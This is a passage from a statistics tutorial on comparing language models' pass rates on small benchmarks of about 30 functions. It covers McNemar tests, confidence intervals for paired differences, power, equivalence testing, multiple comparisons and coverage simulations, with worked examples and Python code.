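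The discount compensates for counts being whole numbers. With eight discordant functions, an 8–0 split has an exact p-value of 0.008 and a 7–1 split has one of 0.070, with no possible value in between. A researcher who calls a result significant when p is below 0.05 would therefore require an 8–0 split, which equally good models produce only 0.8% of the time. This is much stricter than the intended 5% risk of a false positive, so the test misses more real differences. With five or fewer discordant functions, the exact p-value can't fall below 0.0625, even if one model wins on all of them.

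*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with the same 7–1 split. Doctors tested 21 children for over-reactive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the condition only afterwards and one had it only before. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only with the mid-p version.

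Mid-p doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less, but its overall rate stayed below 5% in every case Fagerland and colleagues calculated. The rate can exceed 5% for a particular number of discordant functions. With eight, equally good models split 7–1 or 8–0 7.0% of the time, and both splits are significant under mid-p. The rate is lower for some other numbers, such as 1.6% for seven and 3.9% for nine, and the number of disagreements varies between studies. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the overall rate for 9,595 combinations of sample size, pass rate and strength of association, with 10 to 100 pairs. The mid-p rate never exceeded 4.95%. The exact test's rate never exceeded 3.7% and averaged 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs, though that average gives a lot of weight to pass rates near 0% and 100%. The normal approximation without the correction exceeded 5% fairly often, but never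 5.4%.

They advise against ever using the exact test. Most people would not go that far, and researchers still use it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses exact McNemar tests to compare ways of correcting model-written formal specifications. The exact test guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5%, which will matter to a reader who agrees with Casella that 95% should mean 95%. A more elaborate "unconditional" exact test gives the same guarantee with a rate closer to 5%, but it needs specialised software. For a few dozen functions, mid-p seems the better default, and Arawjo recommends it for pass/fail data on 15 to 100 items. Researchers should choose between the exact and mid-p versions before seeing the results, because a 5–0 split gives p = 0.063 with the exact test and 0.031 with mid-p.

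### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. If one model passes 7 functions that the other fails, and fails 2 that the other passes, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.18 whether there were 30 functions or 300. The difference in pass rates is 16.7 percentage points with 30 functions and 1.7 with 300.

The simplest interval for the difference is the paired Wald interval, which is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. In the example it runs from −2.0 to +35.3 points. It has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single pass rate. Newcombe (1998) criticised it in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* for poor coverage and for limits outside the possible range. If two models agree on all 30 functions, the interval contains only zero, even though 30 agreements don't prove that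 the models are equally good.

Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, fix this in the way Agresti and Coull fixed the interval for one pass rate, by adding a little imaginary data. They add one function to each of the two discordant counts, and therefore two to the total. Write c for the number of functions that only the larger model passes and b for the number that only the smaller one passes. The adjusted shares are

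p_L = (c + 1)/(n + 2) and p_S = (b + 1)/(n + 2),

and the interval is

p_L − p_S ± 1.96 × √[(p_L + p_S − (p_L − p_S)²)/(n + 2)].

For the example:

- p_L is 8/32 = 0.250 and p_S is 3/32 = 0.094, so the adjusted difference is 0.156.
- The standard error is √[(0.344 − 0.024)/32] = 0.100.
- The interval runs from 0.156 − 0.196 to 0.156 + 0.196, or −4.0 to +35.2 points.

The interval is centred on 15.6 points rather than the observed 16.7 because the imaginary functions pull the difference slightly towards zero. The R function documented in *The Wald confidence interval for the difference between paired probabilities* (2024) prints the unadjusted difference next to the adjusted limits, so the estimate it shows is slightly off-centre. For two models that agree on every function, the adjusted interval is −8.7 to +8.7 points, which is much more believable than the unadjusted interval of zero to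 zero.

The interval gives the differences in generalized accuracy that the data don't exclude at the usual 95% standard. On new functions of the same kind, the larger model might be better by as much as 35 points, or the smaller one by as much as 4. Differences near the middle of this range fit the data better than those near the ends. The interval includes zero, so the two models may be equally good. But it also includes gaps of 25 or 30 points, which would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between them, so it would be wrong to report this result as "no difference".

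The calculations take a few lines of Python:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binom, binomtest

n, b, c = 30, 2, 7        # functions; only smaller passes; only larger passes

exact = binomtest(b, b + c).pvalue             # 0.180
mid_p = exact - binom.pmf(b, b + c, 0.5)       # 0.109 (for b != c)

p_L, p_S = (c + 1) / (n + 2), (b + 1) / (n + 2)
diff = p_L - p_S
se = sqrt((p_L + p_S - diff**2) / (n + 2))
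print(diff - 1.96 * se, diff + 1.96 * se)      # -0.040 0.352
```

If the discordant functions split evenly, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of that split.

### When a paper gives only the totals

Many papers report only overall scores, such as 60% and 77%, without the results for each function. Readers then have to compare the scores as if each model had been tested on its own independent set of 30 functions. There are three usual ways to make this comparison.

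The **two-proportion test** assumes that both models have the same pass rate. Pooling their results gives an estimate of that rate, 41 passes in 60 attempts, or 68.3%. Under this assumption, the standard error of the difference is √(0.683 × 0.317 × 2/30), or 12.0 points. The observed difference is 1.39 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.165.

**Fisher's exact test** avoids the normal approximation. It takes the 41 passes and 19 failures as given and calculates the probability that randomly splitting these 60 results into two groups of 30 would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 18 and 23 passes. That probability is 0.267. Fisher's test is cautious for the same reason as the exact McNemar test. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that expresses this caution in Bayesian terms. The one-sided p-value, 0.133 here, equals the posterior probability that the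 smaller model is better, starting from a prior heavily tilted in its favour. That prior has the same effect as adding one pass to the smaller model's results and one failure to the larger model's.

**Newcombe's interval** for the difference between independent samples combines the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit uses the distance from the larger model's pass rate down to its Wilson lower limit (17.6 points) and from the smaller model's pass rate up to its Wilson upper limit (15.4 points). The square root of the sum of their squares is 23.4, and subtracting this from the observed difference of 16.7 points gives a lower limit of −6.7 points. The upper limit uses the distance from the larger model's pass rate up to its Wilson upper limit (11.5 points) and from the smaller model's down to its Wilson lower limit (17.7 points), and comes to +37.8 points. Unlike a check for overlap, this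 method combines the uncertainties the way independent errors combine, so it is a legitimate way to compare two published pass rates.

Each of the three methods gives the same answer for every set of results with these totals, even though the strength of the evidence can differ widely. The table shows the example between the two extremes possible with totals of 18 and 23.

| Only smaller passes | Only larger passes | Standard error of difference | McNemar exact | McNemar mid-p | Bonett–Price interval |
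|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6.8 points | 0.063 | 0.031 | +0.4 to +30.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 9.5 points | 0.180 | 0.109 | −4.0 to +35.2 |
| 7 | 12 | 14.2 points | 0.359 | 0.263 | −11.9 to +43.2 |

In the top row, the larger model passes every function the smaller one passes, and there is fair evidence that it is better. In the bottom row, the two models fail on entirely different functions, and the same five-function lead is very weak evidence that the larger model is better. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.267 in every row. Compared with the exact McNemar test, this is too high for the top two rows and slightly too low for the bottom one. Small models usually find the same functions hard, so a test that uses only the totals will generally understate the evidence for a difference.

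Under Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard error is about as large as one model's own, so a reader can estimate it from that model's published pass rate and recover some of the lost precision. For the smaller model, this gives 8.9 points, while the true paired value is 9.5. The slight underestimate makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is, and the rule describes typical pairs of models on much larger benchmarks. It can help a reader decide whether a published difference deserves a second look, but it can't replace the two discordant counts.

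### The probability that the larger model is better

Most people want to know the probability that the larger model is better. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability if one accepts a prior, but none of these p-values does.

When only the totals are available, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a separate uniform prior for each model's pass rate. In the example, the posteriors are Beta(19, 13) for the smaller model and Beta(24, 8) for the larger. The probability that the larger model has the higher pass rate is 91%, estimated by drawing many pairs of values from the two posteriors and counting how often the larger model's value is higher.

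A simple paired version estimates the share of the discordant functions that the larger model passed. A share above one half means that the larger model has the higher pass rate. Under a uniform prior, a 7–2 split in its favour gives a Beta(8, 3) posterior and a 94.5% probability that the share is above one half. Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate paired model, with uniform priors on both pass rates and a prior on the correlation that favours positive values. It requires sampling rather than a formula, and they regard the unpaired calculation as a reasonable, easier substitute.

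The remaining 5.5% is the probability that the smaller model is better, and it is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value of 0.109. This relation holds for any uneven split, so with this prior the mid-p value has a direct Bayesian interpretation that the exact p-value lacks. That is also some reason to prefer mid-p, and it doesn't depend on counting false positives.

A 94.5% probability that the larger model is better sounds more decisive than a p-value of 0.109, though both come from the same nine functions. One reason is that the probability counts any advantage, however small. If a team would only switch models for a gain of more than 5 points, the relevant probability is lower, about 85% with a uniform prior on the four cells of the table. The result also depends on the prior. A uniform prior treats the two models as equally likely to be better before any testing. Someone who expects the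 larger of two related models to do better would get a probability above 94.5%, while someone comparing an old large model with a new small one might reasonably get a lower one.

### Which method needs which data

The number of functions and the two discordant counts are enough for every paired method above except the more elaborate Bayesian model, which uses the whole two-by-two table.

| What is available | Test | Interval for the difference | Probability that the larger model is better |
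|---|---|---|---|
| The two discordant counts | McNemar, mid-p or exact (0.11 or 0.18) | None, because its width depends on the number of functions | 94.5% |
| The discordant counts and the number of functions | The same | Bonett–Price (−4 to +35 points) | 94.5% |
| Totals only | Two-proportion or Fisher (0.17 or 0.27) | Newcombe (−7 to +38 points) | 91% |

If the two models were tested on different functions, their results can't be paired, and the methods in the bottom row are the right choice rather than a fallback. If the sets partly overlap, for instance because one team dropped a few functions that crashed its machine, the cleanest comparison uses only the functions both models were tested on. This requires results for each named function, because the totals and discordant counts don't show which functions a team left out.

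## What significance tests cannot show with thirty functions

In the running example, the larger model leads by five functions, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11 (mid-p) or 0.18 (exact). Neither is significant at the usual 5% threshold. With 30 functions, a non-significant result was the most likely outcome even if the larger model really is 17 points better.

### The smallest gap that can be significant

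If two models differ on k functions and the same model solves all k, the exact p-value of McNemar's test is 2 × 0.5ᵏ, which is 0.0625 for five functions and 0.031 for six. A gap must therefore be at least six functions out of 30, or 20 percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level. The mid-p version of the test lowers this minimum to five functions, or 16.7 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 functions, a lead of six would be 3.7 points.

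These minimums apply only if the trailing model wins nothing. Each function that it alone passes raises the bar:

| Functions only the trailing model passes | Wins the leader needs, mid-p | Wins the leader needs, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (gap of 16.7 points) | 6 (20.0) |
| 1 | 7 (20.0) | 8 (23.3) |
| 2 | 9 (23.3) | 10 (26.7) |
| 3 | 11 (26.7) | 12 (30.0) |
| 4 | 12 (26.7) | 13 (30.0) |

In the example, the smaller model alone passes two functions. The larger model alone passes seven, and it would have needed nine or ten.

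### The chance of detecting a real difference

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

To calculate power, one has to assume a true gap and a rate of disagreement between the models. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend doing this by simulation. One draws many artificial data sets from the assumed rates, runs the test on each, and counts how often it is significant. For McNemar's test on 30 functions, a computer can also add up the exact probabilities:

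```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def power(n, only_small, only_large, alpha=0.05):
    """Chance that the mid-p test finds the larger model better."""
    disagree, total = only_small + only_large, 0
    for d in range(1, n + 1):                  # discordant functions
        for c in range(d // 2 + 1, d + 1):     # of which the larger model wins c
            mid_p = 2 * binom.sf(c - 1, d, 0.5) - binom.pmf(c, d, 0.5)
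            if mid_p <= alpha:
                total += (binom.pmf(d, n, disagree)
                          * binom.pmf(c, d, only_large / disagree))
    return total

power(30, 2/30, 7/30)    # 0.36
```

The last line assumes that the example's shares are the true ones, so that the larger model alone passes 7/30 of all such functions and the smaller alone passes 2/30. The mid-p test would then detect the difference 36% of the time and the exact test 26% of the time, so a team testing 30 functions would usually miss a real advantage of 17 points.

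If the models disagree on 30% of functions, the true gap has to be about 25 points for the mid-p test to have close to 80% power. This gap, called the minimum detectable effect, is larger than the smallest observed gap that can be significant, and people sometimes confuse the two. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which audits methods for answering questions about videos, points out that smaller effects can still be detected but are "more often missed than found".

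The minimum detectable effect also depends on how often the models disagree. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents act within their authorisation, reports that for exact McNemar tests on 45 scenarios, this effect is 18.5 points if the two sets of results differ on ten scenarios and 42.4 points if they differ on all 45.

### How many functions it would take

A formula gives the approximate number of functions needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

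n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap².

The variance in a paired comparison is the share of discordant functions, which only one of the two models solves, minus the square of the gap between their pass rates. In an unpaired comparison, it is the sum of p(1 − p) over the two models, and n is the number of functions required per model. Detecting a difference between pass rates of 60% and 77% takes about 120 functions per model in an unpaired comparison and about 80 in a paired one.

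Smaller gaps take far more, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. The table assumes pass rates centred on 70%.

| True gap | Unpaired | Paired, models disagree on 30% | Paired, models disagree on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 50 | Impossible |
| 15 points | 140 | 100 | 45 |
| 10 points | 330 | 230 | 110 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 930 | 460 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 5,900 | 2,900 |

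One cell is ruled out because a gap can't exceed the rate of disagreement. The formula relies on the normal approximation, so it is rough for the smallest numbers. The exact test needs somewhat more functions than mid-p. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that detecting a true gap of 25 points with 80% power takes 43 pairs with mid-p and 49 with the exact test, averaged over several settings.

Miller uses the same formula to suggest that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, enough to detect a gap of 3 points. His example assumes scores that vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and don't change from run to run. Pass/fail results vary more, and if two models' results differ on 30% of functions, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 2,600 functions.

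Software for these calculations can mislead. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, looked at what happens when people take the output of a standard unpaired calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. To detect 65% against 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the right answer is 1,028 questions. Three of the five calculators or formulas Kotawala tried led to 515, because their output leaves out a factor of two that the paired calculation needs. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but Miller derives it for paired comparisons, and the two agree.)

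The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter to the people choosing a model. The observed gap is a poor substitute because it can be far from the true one. In the example, the observed gap is 17 points, but its 95% interval runs from −4 to +35, so a study planned around 17 points could include far too few functions. Card and colleagues also warn against computing a finished study's power from its own result, since this only restates the p-value.

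Card and colleagues found in 2020 that language researchers had largely ignored statistical power. For GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, they compared the improvements that papers claimed with the smallest improvement each test set could reliably detect. On the smallest set, which had 147 examples, claimed improvements averaged 1.7 points, but the minimum detectable effect was about 5.3 points. Even two sets with more than 1,700 examples were too small, because the best models already had similar scores near the top of the scale. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements they examined had adequate power. Miller and Kotawala have since adapted the calculation to current language models, and some recent papers, including *SudoBench*, report their minimum detectable effects.

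### Why significant gaps are too large

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. Suppose the larger model's true advantage is 5 points. The exact test on 30 functions can't be significant unless the observed gap is at least 20 points, so every significant result that favours the larger model overstates its advantage at least fourfold. With mid-p the minimum is 16.7 points, which is still more than three times the true advantage.

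If two models disagree on 30% of functions and the true gap is 5 points, the mid-p test is significant only 6% of the time. When the test is significant, the observed gap averages 24 points, nearly five times the true one. In about 9% of those significant results, the smaller model appears better.

Statisticians call the exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, and the reversal a type S error, for sign. Both decline as power rises. In an example from Card and colleagues, two models disagree on 10% of items and truly differ by 2 points. With 500 items, power is about 25% and significant results exaggerate the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. Medical trials have the same problem. According to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), the median power of the trials it studied was 13%, which implies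 a 2.9-fold exaggeration when such a trial reaches significance.

Exaggerated results also mislead researchers planning later studies. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how researchers use an inflated effect to plan a confirmatory trial, make the trial too small, and then conclude that the original finding failed to replicate. A team that saw a significant 20-point gap between two coding models might plan a follow-up with 50 functions. If the true gap is 5 points, the team would need about 930 functions.

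*A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) stresses that the exaggeration appears when people pay attention only to the significant results, and that neither sampling nor p-values create it by themselves. Picking the best of several models has a similar effect. If five models all have a true pass rate of 70% and their results are correlated to a typical degree, the best of them will score about 77% on average on 30 functions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, show that this inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. They estimate it at 0.9 points for the leaders of a 500-task coding benchmark.

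### Why a non-significant result doesn't show a tie

Suppose two models each pass 24 of 30 functions, and each passes three that the other fails. The observed difference is zero and the exact p-value is 1, the highest possible. Yet the 95% Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from −17.3 to +17.3 points, so either model could be well ahead on new functions of the same kind.

Two models can have the same score but get different items right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which take less memory. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those.

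"No significant difference" is an easy result to get in a small study, so it is weak evidence that a small model matches a large one. The wording is more accurate if it includes the sample size. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of reducing bias in LLM judges, tells readers to interpret its non-significant results as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than as no effect. This caution matters much more with 30 functions.

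### Testing whether the small model is as good

To support a claim that two pass rates are equal, a researcher has to choose a margin below which a difference is too small to matter. A finite data set can show that the rates differ by less than some margin, but not that they are exactly equal.

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models is smaller than a chosen margin. It uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, a procedure known as TOST. One tests the hypothesis that the smaller model is worse by the margin or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is better by the margin or more. If both tests reject, the models are equivalent within the margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in its own tail.

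Someone choosing a cheaper model doesn't need to rule out that it is better, so the claim "the small model is as good as the large one" usually needs only a non-inferiority test, which is the first of the two tests. The small model is non-inferior if the lower end of the 90% interval for the difference (small minus large) is above minus the margin.

For the two models with 24 passes each, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±14.5 points, which is enough to show that they are equivalent within 15 points but not within 10. In the running example, the interval for the smaller model minus the larger runs from −32.1 to +0.8 points, so the most anyone could claim is that the smaller model is less than about 32 points worse.

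Thirty functions also limit how narrow an equivalence margin can be. Even if two models agreed on every function, the 90% Bonett–Price interval for the difference in their scores would be ±7.3 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 5 points.

If the models are truly equal, the number of functions needed for 80% power in a non-inferiority test is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × share of discordant functions / margin².

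With 20% of functions discordant, a 10-point margin needs about 125 functions and a 5-point margin about 500. If the small model is actually 2 points worse, a 5-point margin leaves only 3 points to spare, and the number rises to nearly 1,400. Singh gives this formula for two-sided equivalence, but it underestimates the number needed there. Each of the two tests then has an 80% chance of rejecting, and the chance that both do is only about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 corrects this and raises the numbers by almost 40%, to about 170 functions for the 10-point margin and 690 for the 5-point margin.

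Singh also shows that the number of questions needed to compare two models depends more on how often their results differ than on how hard the questions are. By his formula, with a 2-point margin, comparing a compressed model with its original takes 749 questions on GPQA, a hard science test, and 2,164 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which models score higher. GPQA requires fewer because compression changes fewer individual results on it. Comparing a compressed model with its original therefore takes fewer questions than comparing it with an unrelated model of another size.

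Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data. Otherwise they could look at the ±14.5 points above and set the margin at 15 to fit the result. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Other studies do state a margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models from the same tier on 62 questions with a margin of 5 points. Its reason is that this tier and another differ by 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference within the tier would hardly matter to someone choosing a model. It also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on listeners' ratings. The margin was 0.25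 points on a five-point scale, and the 90% interval ran from +0.002 to +0.229. The interval is within the margin, though its lower end is only just above zero.

A difference can be both real and negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 pairs per model and an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages under McNemar's test, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points and all four models passed the equivalence test. With 30 functions, this combination is practically impossible because any significant gap would be too large to be negligible.

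### Comparing more than two models

Comparing every pair of five models takes ten tests. If all five models are equally good and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. These tests share models and functions, so they are not independent and the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests it falls from 0.05 to 0.005. With the exact McNemar test, eight discordant functions that all favour one model give p = 0.008, which is no longer significant, but nine give p = 0.004. The smallest gap that can be significant on 30 functions therefore rises from 20 points to 30. With the mid-p version of the test, the smallest gap is eight functions, or 27 points.

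Holm's procedure gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. With ten comparisons, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose three comparisons give p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040. Bonferroni compares all three with 0.0167, so only the smallest is significant. Holm compares them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

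With ten pairs and 30 functions, Holm helps less than this suggests. An 8–0 split isn't significant if its p-value is the second-smallest, and can be significant only if it is the fifth-smallest or later. Shaffer's procedure, which Arawjo recommends for fewer than 30 items, is less strict because it counts only the pairs that could still be equal. Once one pair of models differs, at most six of the other nine pairs can be equal, since four equal models form six pairs. The second comparison can therefore use 0.05/6, and an 8–0 split is significant at that threshold.

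Software often reports Holm-adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05. Chandrahas (2026) warns in *evalci* that it is a mistake to read more into them. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it in the sorted list, so three comparisons with different raw p-values can all get the same adjusted value (0.065 in his example). He also stresses that the correction should cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper.

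Comparing more pairs of models requires more data. Detecting a difference between 60% and 77% takes about 80 functions for a single comparison, but about 130 with a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models as simulated survey respondents. Correcting for all pairs raised the smallest effect it could detect with 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

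An easier remedy is to make fewer comparisons. A team that only wants to know whether any of four small models beats its current one needs four tests, rather than the ten required to compare all five models with each other. If the team names a single main comparison in advance, that comparison needs no correction for multiple testing, and the team can present the others as exploratory.

### Whether to test at all

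Some researchers prefer to report intervals and leave out significance. Arawjo's software emphasises confidence intervals and effect sizes, and includes p-values mainly because journals and conferences expect them. There is a good case for this approach with so few functions. The result can depend on the version of McNemar's test, and both the tied models above and the running example are "not significant", even though their intervals are very different (−17 to +17 and −4 to +35). Reporting every interval, whether or not it includes zero, also avoids the exaggeration that comes from selecting significant gaps.

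Card and colleagues thought it was premature to give up significance testing. They argued that most comparisons in their field already have the structure of a test, since researchers treat equal performance as the default and try to show that their new model is better. A test also has a known error rate, which is useful when someone has to act on the result. A company that evaluates a new model every month and switches after each apparent improvement will often switch to one that is no better. If it switches only when p is below 0.05, it will switch to at most about 5% of the models that are no better than its current one.

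Intervals don't remove this need, because checking whether a 95% interval contains zero is a significance test, and ten intervals raise the same multiple-comparisons problem as ten tests. But not every decision needs protection against false positives. If two models cost the same and a team must pick one today, it should take the one that passed more functions, even at p = 0.18, because no other choice has better odds. The significance threshold matters when a wrong switch is expensive or when a published claim will influence other people's choices.

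With a few dozen functions, a report should give the confidence interval for the difference first, because it can support claims of both superiority and non-inferiority and shows how wide a range of differences is still consistent with the data. A p-value is a useful addition if the researcher chose the test, the threshold and the comparisons in advance.

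## Simulation studies of intervals and tests on small benchmark sets

So far, the case for the Wilson interval, the Bonett–Price interval and the mid-p test has rested mostly on formulas and exact calculations. Researchers have also tested these methods and their alternatives on large numbers of simulated benchmarks. The simulations agree with the exact calculations for a single pass rate, but they are less conclusive for comparisons of two models. Researchers disagree about which interval to use for these comparisons and whether the bootstrap, a popular resampling method, is safe.

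### How a coverage simulation works

In a real evaluation nobody knows the model's true pass rate, so nobody can check whether an interval contains it. In a simulation the researcher chooses the true rate:

1. Fix a true pass rate, a number of functions and an interval method.
2. Have a computer toss a weighted coin once per function, which gives one imaginary set of results.
3. Calculate the interval from those results and note whether it contains the true rate.
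4. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is the coverage.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binomtest

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
p, n = 0.95, 30                                # true pass rate, functions

def contains_truth(k):
    ci = binomtest(int(k), n).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")
    return ci.low <= p <= ci.high

passes = rng.binomial(n, p, size=20_000)       # 20,000 imaginary studies
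np.mean([contains_truth(k) for k in passes])   # about 0.94
```

An interval's coverage depends heavily on the true pass rate. With 30 functions and a true rate of 70%, exact coverage is 95.3% for the Wald interval and 93.0% for the Wilson interval, so a simulation at that rate alone would favour Wald. At a true rate of 95%, Wald's coverage falls to 78%, below Wilson's. Most studies therefore average over many true rates, and the average depends on which rates they include.

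Simulated coverage also has a standard error. If the real coverage is 95%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 data sets, 1.3 with 300 and 1.5 with 200. Chandrahas used 200 trials to check the bootstrap intervals in his evalci library. That is enough to expose a programming mistake, but not to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 92%.

### One model's pass rate

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates at random, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers. They calculated each interval at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

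The Wald interval's coverage was below the stated level at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated exactly. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low, while the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level at every size. Raising the Wald interval's confidence level doesn't solve the problem, because the interval is then wider than a Wilson interval with the same actual coverage.

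Arawjo ran a second large set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, his statistics package for AI evaluations. He used 12 fixed pass rates (2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%) instead of a uniform spread. He generated 2,000 data sets for each combination of pass rate and size.

He also took real results of language models on large benchmarks, drew small random subsets, and checked whether the interval from each subset contained the model's score on the full benchmark. These results came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection and his own runs of six models on nine benchmarks. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, in percent, for the pass/fail benchmarks.

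| Method | Data | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Synthetic | 69.1 | 80.3 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| | Real | 84.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Percentile bootstrap | Synthetic | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| | Real | 85.5 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Wilson | Synthetic | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| | Real | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
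| Bayesian, uniform prior | Synthetic | 96.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.7 |
| | Real | 96.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.2 |

With 30 items, the Wald interval's coverage is 80% on synthetic data and 91% on real data. The gap comes from the choice of pass rates, since seven of the 12 synthetic rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the Wald interval performs worst. An exact calculation for 30 items puts its average coverage at about 71% for those seven rates and 95% for the other five. The real scores were evidently less extreme, because Wald intervals are widest for scores near 50%, and they were wider on average on the real data (24 points, against 18 on the synthetic data).

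The 80% coverage figure is reasonable for a model that passes nearly all or nearly none of the tasks, but too low for one that passes 60% of them. The Wilson interval's coverage is about 96% in both cases.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulates tests of agents that operate a computer, using even more lopsided success rates. The rates are modelled on real evaluations in which many tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. With three attempts per task, the usual number, the Wald interval covers the true rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval about 95%. The Wald interval does so badly because most tasks end in three successes or three failures, and its width is then zero.

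In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true rates from 50% to 95%. She also found that the Wald interval and the simple bootstrap were the least accurate, and that the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals were better. Across four studies with different true rates, the Wald interval performed poorly and the Wilson interval performed well.

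### Two models

Bowyer and colleagues first simulated comparing two models using only their total scores, which is all some papers report. They drew the models' true success rates independently from the uniform distribution. On small sets, the normal-approximation interval contained the true difference between the rates far too rarely. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution (2.045 for 30 questions) improved coverage, but on the smallest sets the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

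Bowyer and colleagues also tested intervals for the odds ratio, which compares the two models' ratios of passes to failures. Intervals derived from Fisher's exact test covered the true value more often than their stated confidence level requires, and with 30 questions 6.5% of them were infinitely wide. Bayesian intervals with separate uniform priors had close to the stated coverage for both measures. They did not test Newcombe's interval. They acknowledge that better non-Bayesian methods such as Newcombe's exist, but object that these are harder to implement and missing from standard libraries.

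In the simulation of paired comparisons, each model had a random true pass rate, and each pair of models had a random correlation, more often positive than negative. For every question, the computer drew two correlated numbers from bell curves centred to give each model its intended pass rate, and a model passed if its number was above zero. On small sets, only the Bayesian methods came close to nominal coverage. The paired normal-approximation interval and the bootstrap both fell well short.

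This comparison also omitted Bonett and Price's adjusted interval. Arawjo included both that interval and the Bayesian paired method from Bowyer and colleagues, and prefers the adjusted interval. The next table shows percent coverage with 30 items and the lowest coverage in any synthetic scenario at any size.

| 95% interval for the paired difference | Synthetic, 30 items | Real, 30 items | Worst synthetic case |
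|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 98.3 | 97.5 | 91.7 |
| Bayesian paired | 98.0 | 96.6 | 89.0 |
| May–Johnson, modified | 96.4 | 95.6 | 80.0 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 76.4 | 91.0 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted (BCa) bootstrap | 70.3 | 87.6 | 1.0 |

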